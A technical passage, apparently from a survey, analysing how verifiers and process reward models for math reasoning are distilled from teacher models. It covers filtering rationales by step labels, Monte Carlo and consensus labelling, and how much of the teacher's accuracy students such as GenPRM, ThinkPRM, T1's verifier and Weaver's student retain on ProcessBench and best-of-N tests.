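The length limit helps remove a fault that checking rationales against labels cannot detect. When Khalifa and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as a verifier without further training, its accurate rationales were mostly shorter than 3,000 tokens. The inaccurate ones often ran to 7,000 or 8,000, because the model repeated itself or tried one method after another without reaching a verdict. A student trained on such text could learn to do the same.

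The teacher's output needed this filter. With the step-by-step prompt that produced the training data, QwQ-32B-Preview had F1 scores of 40.1 and 36.6 on the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench, compared with 39.1 and 32.7 for random guessing. A prompt that asked only for the first wrong step raised its scores to 65.4 and 69.0. The teacher was probably more accurate on the easier MATH problems in PRM800K, but without the filter, the quality of the training data would have depended on how the prompt was worded.

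Khalifa and colleagues then tested whether the filter needs step labels. The alternative uses only the final answer, keeping a rationale if its last verdict correctly says whether the solution's answer is right. Filtering by final answer left 128,000 rationales, and filtering by step labels left 65,000. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on each set and used it to guide beam search on MATH problems. The student trained on the set filtered by step labels was clearly the better verifier, with about half as much data.

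This may be because filtering only by final answer let rationales into the training set even when their step verdicts contradicted the human labels. At most 65,000 of the 128,000 rationales could also have passed the step filter. If the other rules were the same, at least 63,000, or nearly half, contained such a contradiction.

### Right verdicts that rest on wrong checking

The step filter compares verdicts without checking the reasoning behind them. In Tim's cable problem, the human label for step 2 would be "incorrect", because the solution overlooks the word "each". Suppose the teacher also marks step 2 incorrect, but its rationale says the 20% discount should apply to Netflix as well. Because the verdicts match, the filter keeps the rationale in the training set, and the student learns the wrong explanation for the error.

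The filter is weakest on correct solutions, because a rationale that marks every step "correct" without recalculating anything will match every label. Nearly half of ThinkPRM's training examples are about correct solutions, and the filter does not separate careful approval from automatic approval. Flawed solutions are a harder test, because the teacher has to approve every step before the error and then stop at the error. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "spurious chains may still exist".

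One of their examples shows how poorly a verdict can match the reasoning before it. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model was checking a flawed geometry solution. Its rationale described a symmetry argument as "a bit hand-wavy" and questioned whether the solution had established a key property of a quadrilateral. It still concluded that the answer was probably right, and the verdict was "yes, but with some reservations". A filter would discard this rationale only because the solution was wrong, and would keep the same reasoning about a correct solution.

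### Using the teacher's mistakes

*R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also filters a teacher's rationales with PRM800K's human labels, but it uses the rejected ones too. The teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judged one step at a time and wrote four analyses of each. An analysis reviews the earlier steps, examines the purpose of the current step, checks its consistency and calculations, and ends with "Yes" or "No".

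Training had two stages. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, learned to reproduce about 289,000 analyses whose verdicts matched the human labels. The second stage used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of texts. Each pair consisted of an analysis with the right verdict and one of the teacher's analyses with the wrong verdict. Training made the student more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second, compared with a frozen copy of itself.

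The ProcessBench results help separate what the labels and the analyses contributed:

| Verifier | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 57.4 |
| Discriminative student trained on human labels only | 56.5 |
| Student after the first stage | 65.2 |
| Student after the second stage | 70.4 |

Both trained students started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The labels corrected the teacher's errors, and the teacher's analyses gave the student more to learn from than the labels did. Training on both the labels and the analyses produced a verifier that beat the teacher and the student trained on labels alone.

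Extra computation explains part of the lead over the discriminative student, which scores each step once. She and colleagues averaged ten analyses per step for their own student and also gave the teacher ten attempts. With one analysis per step, their student scored 61.3 after the second stage.

### Replacing the human annotators

Human step labels are expensive, and PRM800K covers only MATH problems. Developers can get labels automatically by asking a large model to judge each step, or by the Monte Carlo method, in which a model completes the solution several times from the end of each step. The step's label depends on how many completions reach the known answer, so this method needs final answers but no judge.

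Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter discriminative students on labels from each source. The judge's labels and one set of Monte Carlo labels covered the same 860,000 solutions. The researchers also used Math-Shepherd, an older public dataset of Monte Carlo labels.

| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
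| Judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Human labels gave the best F1 with the fewest examples. Although they came only from MATH problems, they also gave the best results on the harder olympiad problems. Monte Carlo labels gave the best F1 on GSM8K (74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels), but only 19.8 on Omni-MATH, compared with 44.3 for human labels.

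The arithmetic of the Monte Carlo method helps explain this collapse. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues ran eight completions from each step and labelled the step correct if at least one reached the known answer. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that a completion succeeds only 10% of the time. The chance that all eight fail is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43,$$

so the method would label 43% of such steps incorrect. It also makes the opposite mistake. If a completion has a 10% chance of repairing an error, the method labels the wrong step correct 57% of the time. On easy problems, the completing model rarely fails after a correct step, so there is less noise.

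The student's errors fit this pattern. On Omni-MATH, the student trained on the new Monte Carlo data located only 12.1% of the errors and passed only 54.4% of the correct solutions. Results got worse as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues raised the required number of successful completions above one.

The best-of-8 scores almost reverse the F1 ranking. Among the three larger data sources, the new Monte Carlo labels come first and the human labels last. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to best-of-N counting only final answers, so a verifier is penalized for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the student trained on human labels caught the faulty step 38.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.8% for the student trained on Math-Shepherd.

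This explanation is plausible, but the best-of-8 figures are weak evidence for it. The first three differ by only one point, Math-Shepherd doesn't fit the reversed order, and simple majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all four students. The comparison does establish that best-of-N scores can hide large differences in how well verifiers find errors.

Monte Carlo labels also change what a score means. A human label records whether a step is correct, while a Monte Carlo label records whether the solution can still reach the correct answer from there. At the last step, no work remains, so the label depends only on whether the final answer is right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that for students trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last step's score worked best as the score for the whole solution. For students trained on human or judge labels, multiplying the step scores or taking the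 lowest worked better.

### Keeping only what two sources agree on

A judge and Monte Carlo completions can be wrong for different reasons. The judge may misread a step, while the completions may fail because the rest of the problem is hard. Consensus filtering therefore keeps a solution only if both sources agree on where the first error is, or that there is none.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues applied this filter to their 860,000 solutions and kept about 40%. At this scale, a student trained on the filtered solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. It did only about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, but needed less than half the data.

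A larger experiment, in which the filter reduced 3 million examples to 1.5 million, compared two kinds of Monte Carlo label. Soft labels give the share of successful completions, and hard labels round every share above zero up to 1. The two performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels did substantially better afterward. A correct step in a difficult problem may have a soft label of only 0.3, which trains the student to score valid reasoning too low.

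Zhang, Zheng and colleagues built Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the teacher of T1's PRM, using consensus filtering and hard labels. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter judge that helped select its training data. On Omni-MATH it located 55.2% of the errors, while the judge located 36.6%. A student can therefore surpass its teacher without human step labels if another source of information removes enough of the teacher's mistakes.

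Both sources can also be language models. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined PRM800K with Math-Shepherd and kept only steps where several models agreed on the location of the error. With 400,000 training examples from each dataset, the filtered mixture produced a better verifier for best-of-N than either original. The mixture was also more varied than either dataset alone, so the filter may not explain all of the improvement.

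### GenPRM: consensus filtering for written checks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended consensus filtering to generative verifiers in *GenPRM*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate up to 2,048 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and kept only the problems for which it produced both correct and incorrect solutions.

A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, then completed the solutions from each step. Harder problems got more completions. Each step got 128 if fewer than 10% of attempts at the problem succeeded, 64 if 10% to 90% did, and 32 if more than 90% did.

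More completions make it less likely that a correct step in a hard problem will look wrong. But under the rule that one success is enough, they also make it easier for a wrong step to look right. If 5% of completions recover from an error, at least one of 128 will almost certainly do so. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how much each step changes the chance of success, which they call relative progress estimation:

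$$P_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate before step } t}.$$

They label step $t$ correct if $P_t$ is at least 0.8. Suppose that in Tim's problem, 48 of 64 completions reach 34 when they start after step 1. After step 2, which misreads the price of the bundle, only 6 of 64 do, because few completions go back and correct it. Then

$$P_2 = \frac{6/64}{48/64} = 0.125,$$

and the step counts as incorrect. The older rule would have called it correct, because six completions succeeded.

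The threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose a step makes no difference and the true success rate stays at 50%. With 64 completions from before the step and 64 from after it, fewer will succeed after it than before nearly half the time, and a threshold of 1 would then label the step incorrect. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter student, ProcessBench F1 was 72.3 with a threshold of 1, 75.2 with a threshold of 0.8, and 73.2 with the older rule.

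However, a low ratio does not prove that a step is wrong, because a valid step may lead to a long and difficult method, so fewer completions succeed. This is one reason to also use a judge.

The judge in GenPRM is QwQ-32B, a later version of ThinkPRM's teacher, and it also writes the rationales. For each step, it writes an analysis in words and then a short program to check the step. The pipeline runs the program and inserts the output into the text, and QwQ-32B continues from there. If the output contradicts the analysis, the model usually keeps reasoning until the two agree. At the end, it gives the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none.

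Zhao and colleagues discarded a solution if the judge and relative progress estimation gave different labels for any of its steps. This removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 examples, which they used to train students with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

The written checks mattered much more than the labelling rule. A 7-billion-parameter student that Zhao and colleagues trained on the same 23,000 examples, with only "Yes" or "No" for each step, had an F1 of 60.0. The full version reached 75.2 with one rationale per step. That 15-point gain compares with 2 points from changing the labelling rule. Most of the benefit came from the analysis in words. With eight rationales per step, students scored 78.8 when trained only on the analyses, 69.6 when trained only on the programs, and 80.5 when trained on both.

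### How much data is enough?

How the teacher's data affects the student's reliability depends on what the student can already do. ThinkPRM's 1,000 rationales were enough for students that had already learned to write long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter student gave no usable verdict on more than half of the olympiad solutions. It got stuck in loops, ran out of space or solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution. After training, it failed to give a usable verdict on fewer than 3%. Much of what it learned was therefore to finish the task in the required form, which takes few examples.

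Khalifa and colleagues also trained students with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on the larger set of 65,000 rationales. The smaller student received about 2,000 updates instead of fewer than 100. Both students became better at choosing among solutions to MATH-500 problems but lost some accuracy on tasks outside mathematics. The larger set is therefore the better choice for a verifier needed only for problems like those in MATH, but more rationales about the same kind of problem can harm a verifier that will face a wider range of tasks.

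Students without earlier training in long reasoning seem to need more training data. R-PRM's student kept improving with more data, scoring 60.1 on ProcessBench after training on 64,000 analyses and 65.2 after about 285,000.

Discriminative students have no rationales to learn from and need the most examples. ThinkPRM's 14-billion-parameter student did better on ProcessBench than a discriminative one that started from the same model and trained on all 98,000 examples in PRM800K. Chen and colleagues found that a discriminative PRM's accuracy stayed flat early in training, then jumped, and then rose slowly. A developer who tries a small dataset first could stop before the jump and wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

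### Errors that the teacher and the filter share

Filtering one source's labels against another's removes a mistake only if the two sources don't both make it. Suppose two sources each mislabel 20% of solutions, and whenever both are wrong they give the same wrong label. A developer keeps only the solutions whose labels match.

| Overlap between the mistakes | Solutions kept | Wrong labels among those kept |
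|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance (both wrong on 4% of solutions) | 68% | 5.9% |
| Partial (both wrong on 10%) | 80% | 12.5% |
| Complete (both wrong on 20%) | 100% | 20% |

As the mistakes overlap more, the filter catches fewer wrong labels and more data survives. A high survival rate therefore doesn't show that the labels are clean.

Language models' mistakes overlap, as Iyengar found with eight judges, so a filter that requires several models to agree would still keep many of the same false acceptances. Using related models may make the problem worse. GenPRM's generator, completing model and teacher all come from Alibaba's Qwen family, as do the judge and completing models behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

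Monte Carlo labels are a more independent check, but they can also miss errors. If a solution makes an unjustified claim that happens to be true, the completions still reach the right answer and the label is "correct". A lenient judge may also accept the claim, in which case the example survives consensus filtering and teaches the student to accept the gap in the reasoning. Even Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which learned from filtered labels, found the faulty step in only 53.9% of the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. T1's PRM then learned from this model's scores, so it could inherit any systematic errors in them.

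Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *What to Practice and What to Trust* that a text-to-image student's accuracy at drawing objects in contact fell by 13.8 points when 9.8% of its training images showed objects floating in mid-air. Both the teacher and the automatic checker tended to miss this error.

GenPRM runs a program, which adds a check that doesn't depend on a language model's arithmetic. But the teacher still writes the program. If it misreads Tim's problem in the same way as the generator, the program will multiply 10 by 0.8, return 8, and appear to confirm the mistake.

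## How much of the teacher's accuracy does the student keep?

A student can score higher than it did before distillation, and even higher than a well-known large model, and still score much lower than its teacher. Measuring how much of the teacher's accuracy the student keeps requires the teacher's score on the same test, which several of the best-known studies don't report.

### Two measures of retention

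The simplest measure divides the student's accuracy, $A_S$, by the teacher's, $A_T$:

$$\text{accuracy ratio} = \frac{A_S}{A_T}.$$

In best-of-N this ratio flatters the student, because majority voting solves many of the problems without any verifier. A stricter measure counts only what each verifier adds to the accuracy of the vote, $A_V$:

$$\text{share of the gain} = \frac{A_S - A_V}{A_T - A_V}.$$

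The accuracy ratio and the share of the gain can differ widely, as a result from T1 shows. Kang and colleagues had a distilled generative verifier with 1 billion parameters choose among 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. It reached 45.4% accuracy, while majority voting over the same solutions reached 45.8%. They did not test the teacher, GPT-4o-mini, as a verifier. If it had reached 55%, the student's accuracy ratio would be 45.4/55, or 83%. Majority voting, which uses no verifier, would also have a ratio of 83%. The student's share of the gain would be (45.4 − 45.8)/(55 − 45.8), or −4%, and it would be negative for any teacher that beats majority voting.

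The share of the gain is unstable when the teacher barely beats the vote, because a difference of a few test problems can then move it from 100% to zero. It also changes with the number of samples, and it can't be calculated on ProcessBench, where the verifier judges single solutions and there is no vote to compare against. That leaves the accuracy ratio, which is best read alongside the student's score before training.

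A student can score higher than its teacher. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained one student on all of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's labels, and it reached 76% of the teacher's ProcessBench score. Their Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which learned from filtered labels, reached 120%, so a ratio above 100% reflects the filtering as well as the distillation.

### GenPRM: little loss at 7 billion parameters, a large one at 1.5 billion

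GenPRM is the clearest test of how a student's size affects how much of the teacher's accuracy it keeps, because Zhao and colleagues trained it in three sizes on the same 23,000 examples. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench. For the right-hand column, they averaged the student's scores from eight judgments of each step.

| Verifier | One judgement | Eight judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 |
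| GenPRM-7B | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the 1.5-billion-parameter student beats GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model from OpenAI, and that the 7-billion-parameter student beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a discriminative PRM about ten times its size. Both results depend on using eight judgements. With one judgement, the smaller student is 4.6 points behind GPT-4o and the larger one is 3.1 points behind the 72-billion-parameter PRM. On MATH problems, each GenPRM judgement of a solution is about 2,800 tokens long, so eight take about 22,000 tokens, whereas a discriminative PRM only has to read the solution.

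GPT-4o is also easy to beat by now. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for newer commercial models prompted to act as judges, with GPT-5.4-Instruct at 79.4 and Claude-4.7-Opus at 79.3. GenPRM-7B with eight judgements scores about the same, and GenPRM-1.5B is 16 points behind.

GenPRM's teacher was QwQ-32B, which does not appear in the results. The results do include its predecessor, QwQ-32B-Preview, and with one judgement the three students reach 80%, 105% and 109% of that model's score. Their ratios to QwQ-32B are probably lower, since the later model is likely to be the better judge.

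The 32-billion-parameter student is as large as the teacher and learned from the same data as the smaller students, so comparing them with it indicates how much accuracy they lose because of their size. With one judgement, GenPRM-7B keeps 97% of the 32-billion-parameter student's score and GenPRM-1.5B keeps 74%. With eight judgements, they keep 97% and 77%. Most of the loss thus occurs below 7 billion parameters, and more data of the same kind would probably not recover it. Training the 7-billion-parameter student on all the examples instead of a quarter of them raised F1 by 3.5 points, from 71.7 to 75.2, while going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised it by 18 points.

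The averages also hide an odd weakness in the smallest student:

| Verifier | GSM8K: first errors located | GSM8K: correct solutions passed | Omni-MATH: first errors located | Omni-MATH: correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| GenPRM-1.5B, one judgement | 37.0% | 92.7% | 45.2% | 68.7% |
| GenPRM-1.5B, eight judgements | 34.8% | 97.4% | 51.3% | 80.1% |
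| GenPRM-7B, one judgement | 67.7% | 94.0% | 63.5% | 77.4% |

GenPRM-1.5B is as good as GPT-4o on olympiad problems but locates only about half as many errors as GPT-4o on grade-school problems. The 7-billion-parameter student doesn't have this weakness, although both students were trained only on problems from MATH. That training may have left the smaller student unprepared for word problems, but it doesn't explain the weakness by itself.

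Averaging repeated judgements raises the smallest student's F1 by 8 points on Omni-MATH but lowers it slightly on GSM8K, from 52.8 to 51.3. (One table in the paper gives 81.0 instead of 51.3, but only 51.3 fits the reported average.) Averaging removes errors that vary from one judgement to the next. But if the student overlooks the same mistake in six judgements out of eight, averaging makes it consistently accept a solution that a single judgement would sometimes have correctly rejected.

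Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the student's rationales help a generator correct its work. Two generators solved problems from four test sets, received critiques of the steps the verifier marked as wrong, and revised their solutions up to three times. With GenPRM-7B as the critic, average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 51.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model from which GenPRM-7B was trained, raised it only to 47.2%, and generators that criticised their own solutions reached 46.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from distillation rather than from what the starting model could already do.

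### ThinkPRM: a gain of 71 points, and what it consists of

Khalifa and colleagues tested ThinkPRM on the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench, before and after training on 1,000 filtered rationales. They also trained the teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, on its own filtered rationales. The last column gives the share of outputs without a readable verdict.

| Model | OlympiadBench, before and after | Omni-MATH, before and after | Unusable outputs on OlympiadBench |
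|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.0 → 76.3 | 5.4 → 75.7 | 51.4% → 1.4% |
| Student, 7 billion | 44.8 → 73.4 | 45.7 → 74.0 | 18.2% → 1.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 72.8 → 87.3 | 67.8 → 85.7 | 13.3% → 2.3% |
| Teacher, 32 billion | 50.6 → 73.1 | 55.5 → 73.2 | 7.9% → 15.1% |

On OlympiadBench, the 1.5-billion-parameter student reaches 151% of the untrained teacher's score, and the 14-billion-parameter student reaches 173%. These ratios are a poor measure of retention because the 14-billion-parameter model already outscored the teacher before distillation, probably as a result of its earlier training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. With the prompt that worked best for the teacher, the ratios fall to 117% and 133%.

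The last row of the table shows that training on the filtered rationales raised the teacher's own score on OlympiadBench by 23 points, although the teacher had written all of them. The gain came from training on a selection of its better work in a consistent format. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's score is 104% of the trained teacher's. This comparison still favours the student, because Khalifa and colleagues found the teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, hard to train with LoRA, and it still produced many unusable outputs after training.

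Size matters less here than in GenPRM. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students and the trained teacher score within about three points of each other, and only the 14-billion-parameter student stands out.

#### Why another paper gives the same model 59

Fan and colleagues list ThinkPRM-14B with an F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench. On the two olympiad-level parts, they list 53.9 and 52.9, over 30 points below the 87.3 and 85.7 that Khalifa and colleagues give.

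The likely explanation is that the two papers use different scoring rules. Fan and colleagues use the official F1, which requires a verifier to locate the first wrong step. Khalifa and colleagues prompt the verifier to critique each step and then answer "yes" or "no" for the whole solution. A yes-or-no rule would give a verifier credit for rejecting Tim's answer of 42 dollars even if it marked step 3 as the first error instead of step 2, but the official F1 would not.

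Khalifa and colleagues don't spell out their formula, but their figures for random guessing, 39.1 and 32.7, are a clue. The standard F1 for yes-or-no decisions is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) and recall (the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts). About 34% of the OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench are correct, and 24% of the Omni-MATH ones. A verifier that tosses a coin has a precision equal to those shares and a recall of 50%, so its F1 is

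$$\frac{2 \times 0.34 \times 0.5}{0.34 + 0.5} \approx 0.40 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2 \times 0.24 \times 0.5}{0.24 + 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

These values nearly match the published ones. Random guessing would score far lower under the official rule, because the guess would also have to identify the right step.

Whether the student beats its teacher depends on the scoring rule. The teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, has an official F1 of 71.5, so by Fan and colleagues' figure ThinkPRM-14B keeps 83% of its teacher's score. The student seems much better than the teacher at deciding whether a solution is sound, and somewhat worse at finding where it fails. The 83% is provisional, since Fan and colleagues don't explain how they ran ThinkPRM, and a different prompt or output limit could have lowered its score. Whether or not the 83% holds, ThinkPRM's own figures can't be compared with GenPRM's.

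#### Better judgement or fewer lost outputs?

Part of the 1.5-billion-parameter student's 71-point gain came simply from finishing the task. We can roughly estimate how much if we assume that a missing verdict counts as a failure to accept, that missing verdicts fall evenly on correct and flawed solutions, and that precision and recall are equal after training.

If training had made every output usable without improving the verdicts, the OlympiadBench score would have risen from 5 to about 10. If it had improved the verdicts but left half of the outputs unusable, the score would have risen to about 50. Making the outputs usable therefore accounts for between 5 and 26 points of the 71-point gain, depending on which change one counts first.

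Some of the remaining gain also comes from the student learning to accept correct solutions at all, rather than from better mathematics. Even with every output usable, its starting score would be about 10, far below the 39.1 for random guessing. Under this scoring rule, a verifier scores that low when it rejects almost everything. Measured from random guessing instead of from 5.0, the student's gain is 37 points, which is still large.

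By the same calculation, fewer lost outputs account for about a third of the 14-billion-parameter student's gain on OlympiadBench and about two-fifths of its gain on Omni-MATH. The remaining 9 or 10 points on each test come from better judgement by a model that was already a decent verifier.

#### The comparison with 712,000 human labels

ThinkPRM-14B, whose rationales depended on only about 8,000 step labels, scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than the discriminative PRM trained on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K. The lead was 15 points on 200 Omni-MATH solutions when ThinkPRM was prompted to recheck its work several times. When the 1.5-billion-parameter versions guided beam search on 100 MATH-500 problems, ThinkPRM led by about 5 points.

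ThinkPRM's lead over the discriminative PRM was smaller in best-of-N on the same 100 problems, where Khalifa and colleagues describe it as better or comparable. One possible reason is that ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1. F1 depends only on whether each score falls on the right side of a threshold, but best-of-N has to rank the accepted solutions, and scores of 0.99 and 0.98 are weak evidence that one solution is better than the other.

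### T1: a distilled verifier that barely beats the vote

T1's students are much smaller. Kang and colleagues compared them with majority voting at every sample count. The table shows weighted best-of-N accuracy with 64 samples per problem. In each row, the same small model wrote and judged the solutions.

| Model and test | Majority voting | Untrained verifier | Distilled verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
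| SmolLM2-360M, MATH-500 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH-500 | 42.8% | 43.0% | 44.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 45.8% | 46.0% | 45.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M, GSM8K | 28.5% | 28.5% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 61.7% | 62.6% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 69.5% | 70.6% | 71.9% |

On GSM8K, every distilled student beat the vote, by 2.4 to 4.3 points. On MATH-500, the two smaller students beat it by less than two points, and the largest, the Llama student, trailed it by 0.4 points. That gap is two problems out of 500, so it is fair to conclude that the Llama student added nothing over the vote on MATH-500. Its 2.4-point lead on GSM8K corresponds to about 32 of 1,319 problems.

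The verifiers helped little without training. Accuracy with the untrained SmolLM2 verifier exactly matched that of majority voting at every sample count on both tests, so its scores didn't improve the choice of answer.

The distilled Llama verifier's lead over majority voting shrinks as the number of samples per problem grows. On MATH-500, the verifier beat majority voting by 4.6 points with two samples (31.6% against 27.0%), 2.8 with four, 1.2 with eight and 0.4 with sixteen. With only two samples, a vote can't choose between two different answers, so even a mediocre verifier helps. With more samples, voting improves without a verifier, while the verifier's mistakes add weight to common wrong answers. Reporting only the result for two or four samples will therefore make the student look better than reporting the result for 64.

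The Llama student judged 80.9% of individual MATH-500 solutions correctly. A verifier that rejected every solution would have been right about 73% of the time, because only about 27% of the solutions were correct. The student accepted 78% of the correct solutions, and the published figures imply that it also accepted about 18% of the wrong ones. These rates are close to those in the earlier example of false acceptance.

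For the student's rates, the formula for equally hard problems gives a limit of 62%, but the actual accuracy with 64 samples was 45.4%. The two selection methods differ, but the gap is what one would expect if the correct solutions the student accepts are mostly for easy problems, which the vote gets right anyway.

A second stage of verification by the distilled verifier raised accuracy on MATH-500 only slightly, from 45.4% to 46.0%. The distilled PRM, trained to reproduce the scores of a 7-billion-parameter PRM, reached 47.4%. That is eight more problems than the vote, too few to show that distilling scores works better than distilling rationales at this size.

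Because the teacher, GPT-4o-mini, never judged the same solutions, it isn't clear whether the student failed to learn the teacher's ability or the teacher had little to pass on. GPT-4o-mini might have raised the vote's accuracy on MATH-500 by only a few points. If so, the remedy would be a better teacher rather than a larger student.

### Weaver: an ensemble of 33 verifiers in a 400-million-parameter student

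The highest reported retention comes from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026). Its teacher, Weaver, combines up to 33 existing judges and reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The paper trains a student with 400 million parameters, about the size of SmolLM2-360M, to output Weaver's combined score.

It is hard to decide how much such a teacher should trust each verifier. A plain average works poorly because the verifiers' accuracy differed by up to 37.5 points. Weights learned from plentiful labels beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but labels are scarce in practice, so Weaver estimates the weights from how often the verifiers agree.

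Let $\pi$ be the share of solutions that are correct, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimate from labels for 1% of the test data. Suppose verifier $i$ accepts correct solutions at rate $a_i$ and wrong ones at rate $b_i$. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, they both accept a solution with probability

$$\Pr(\text{both accept}) = \pi\, a_i a_j + (1-\pi)\, b_i b_j.$$

We can measure the left side without knowing which solutions are correct. We can also measure each verifier's overall acceptance rate, which equals $\pi a_i + (1-\pi) b_i$. Many verifiers give us enough of these equations to solve for the unknown rates. Weaver discards the verifiers that seem unreliable and uses Bayes' rule to turn the votes of the others into a probability that the solution is correct.

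These estimates depend on the assumption that the verifiers make independent mistakes. Suppose half the solutions are correct ($\pi = 0.5$) and two verifiers each accept 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, both accept 34% of all solutions, and the equations return the right rates. If they always make the same mistakes, both accept 50%, and the equations return $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the rates of a perfect verifier. Language models share many of their mistakes, as Iyengar found, so Weaver may overestimate the accuracy of some verifiers, and a student trained on its scores would inherit that overconfidence.

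With Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the generator, Weaver averaged 87.7% on several reasoning and mathematics tests. Its reported gain over majority voting was 13.5%, though it is unclear whether this means percentage points.

The student keeps most of Weaver's accuracy, but the paper reports the amount in three ways: 98.7% of Weaver's "full accuracy" in the abstract, 98.7% of the "accuracy gains" in the introduction, and 98.2% of the gains in a figure caption. If the 98.7% refers to full accuracy, the student's average would be 86.6%, 1.1 points below Weaver's, and the student would keep about 92% of Weaver's lead over majority voting. If it refers to that lead, the loss is only 0.2 points.

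Weaver's 400-million-parameter student does surprisingly well, given that T1's 1-billion-parameter student added nothing on MATH-500. But Weaver's setup favours its student. The solutions it judges come from a 70-billion-parameter generator and are correct much more often than those of a 1-billion-parameter model, and its teacher pools many verifiers. Its training material probably also came from the benchmarks used to test it, since Weaver estimates its weights from solutions to the test problems. A student trained this way can learn which kinds of answer tend to be right on a particular benchmark without learning to check a solution. The 98% figure is therefore best read as accuracy retained on familiar problems.

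Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that the student reduces the computing needed for verification by up to 99.97%. This is plausible because 33 verifiers averaging 40 billion parameters have about 3,300 times as many parameters as the student. But the figure leaves out the generator, which still has to write every solution. If each verifier reads each solution once, the ensemble uses about 19 times as much computing as a 70-billion-parameter generator uses to write the solutions, so replacing the ensemble with the student cuts total computing by about 95%. The total saving is larger if some of the judges write out their reasoning.

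### Retention side by side

In the table below, a dash means the test involves no vote. Where nobody tested the teacher, the accuracy ratio is unknown, and a figure in brackets uses QwQ-32B-Preview in place of the teacher.

| Teacher | Student | Test | Accuracy ratio | Share of the gain over majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 7B discriminative PRM, unfiltered labels | ProcessBench | 76% | – |
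| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, filtered labels | ProcessBench | 120% | – |
| QwQ-32B | GenPRM-1.5B, one judgement | ProcessBench | Teacher not tested (80%) | – |
| QwQ-32B | GenPRM-7B, one judgement | ProcessBench | Teacher not tested (105%) | – |
| QwQ-32B | GenPRM-32B, one judgement | ProcessBench | Teacher not tested (109%) | – |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | ThinkPRM-1.5B | OlympiadBench, yes or no | 117% to 151%, depending on the teacher's prompt | – |
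| QwQ-32B-Preview | ThinkPRM-14B | OlympiadBench, yes or no | 133% to 173%, depending on the teacher's prompt | – |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | ThinkPRM-14B | ProcessBench, official F1 | 83% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | T1's 1B generative verifier | MATH-500, 64 samples | Teacher not tested | None (0.4 points below the vote) |
| GPT-4o-mini | T1's 1B generative verifier | GSM8K, 64 samples | Teacher not tested | Unknown (2.4 points above the vote) |
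| Weaver, up to 33 verifiers | 400M discriminative verifier | Reasoning and mathematics tests | About 99% | 92% to 99%, depending on the reading |

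## Which errors does a small verifier miss, and can tools catch them?

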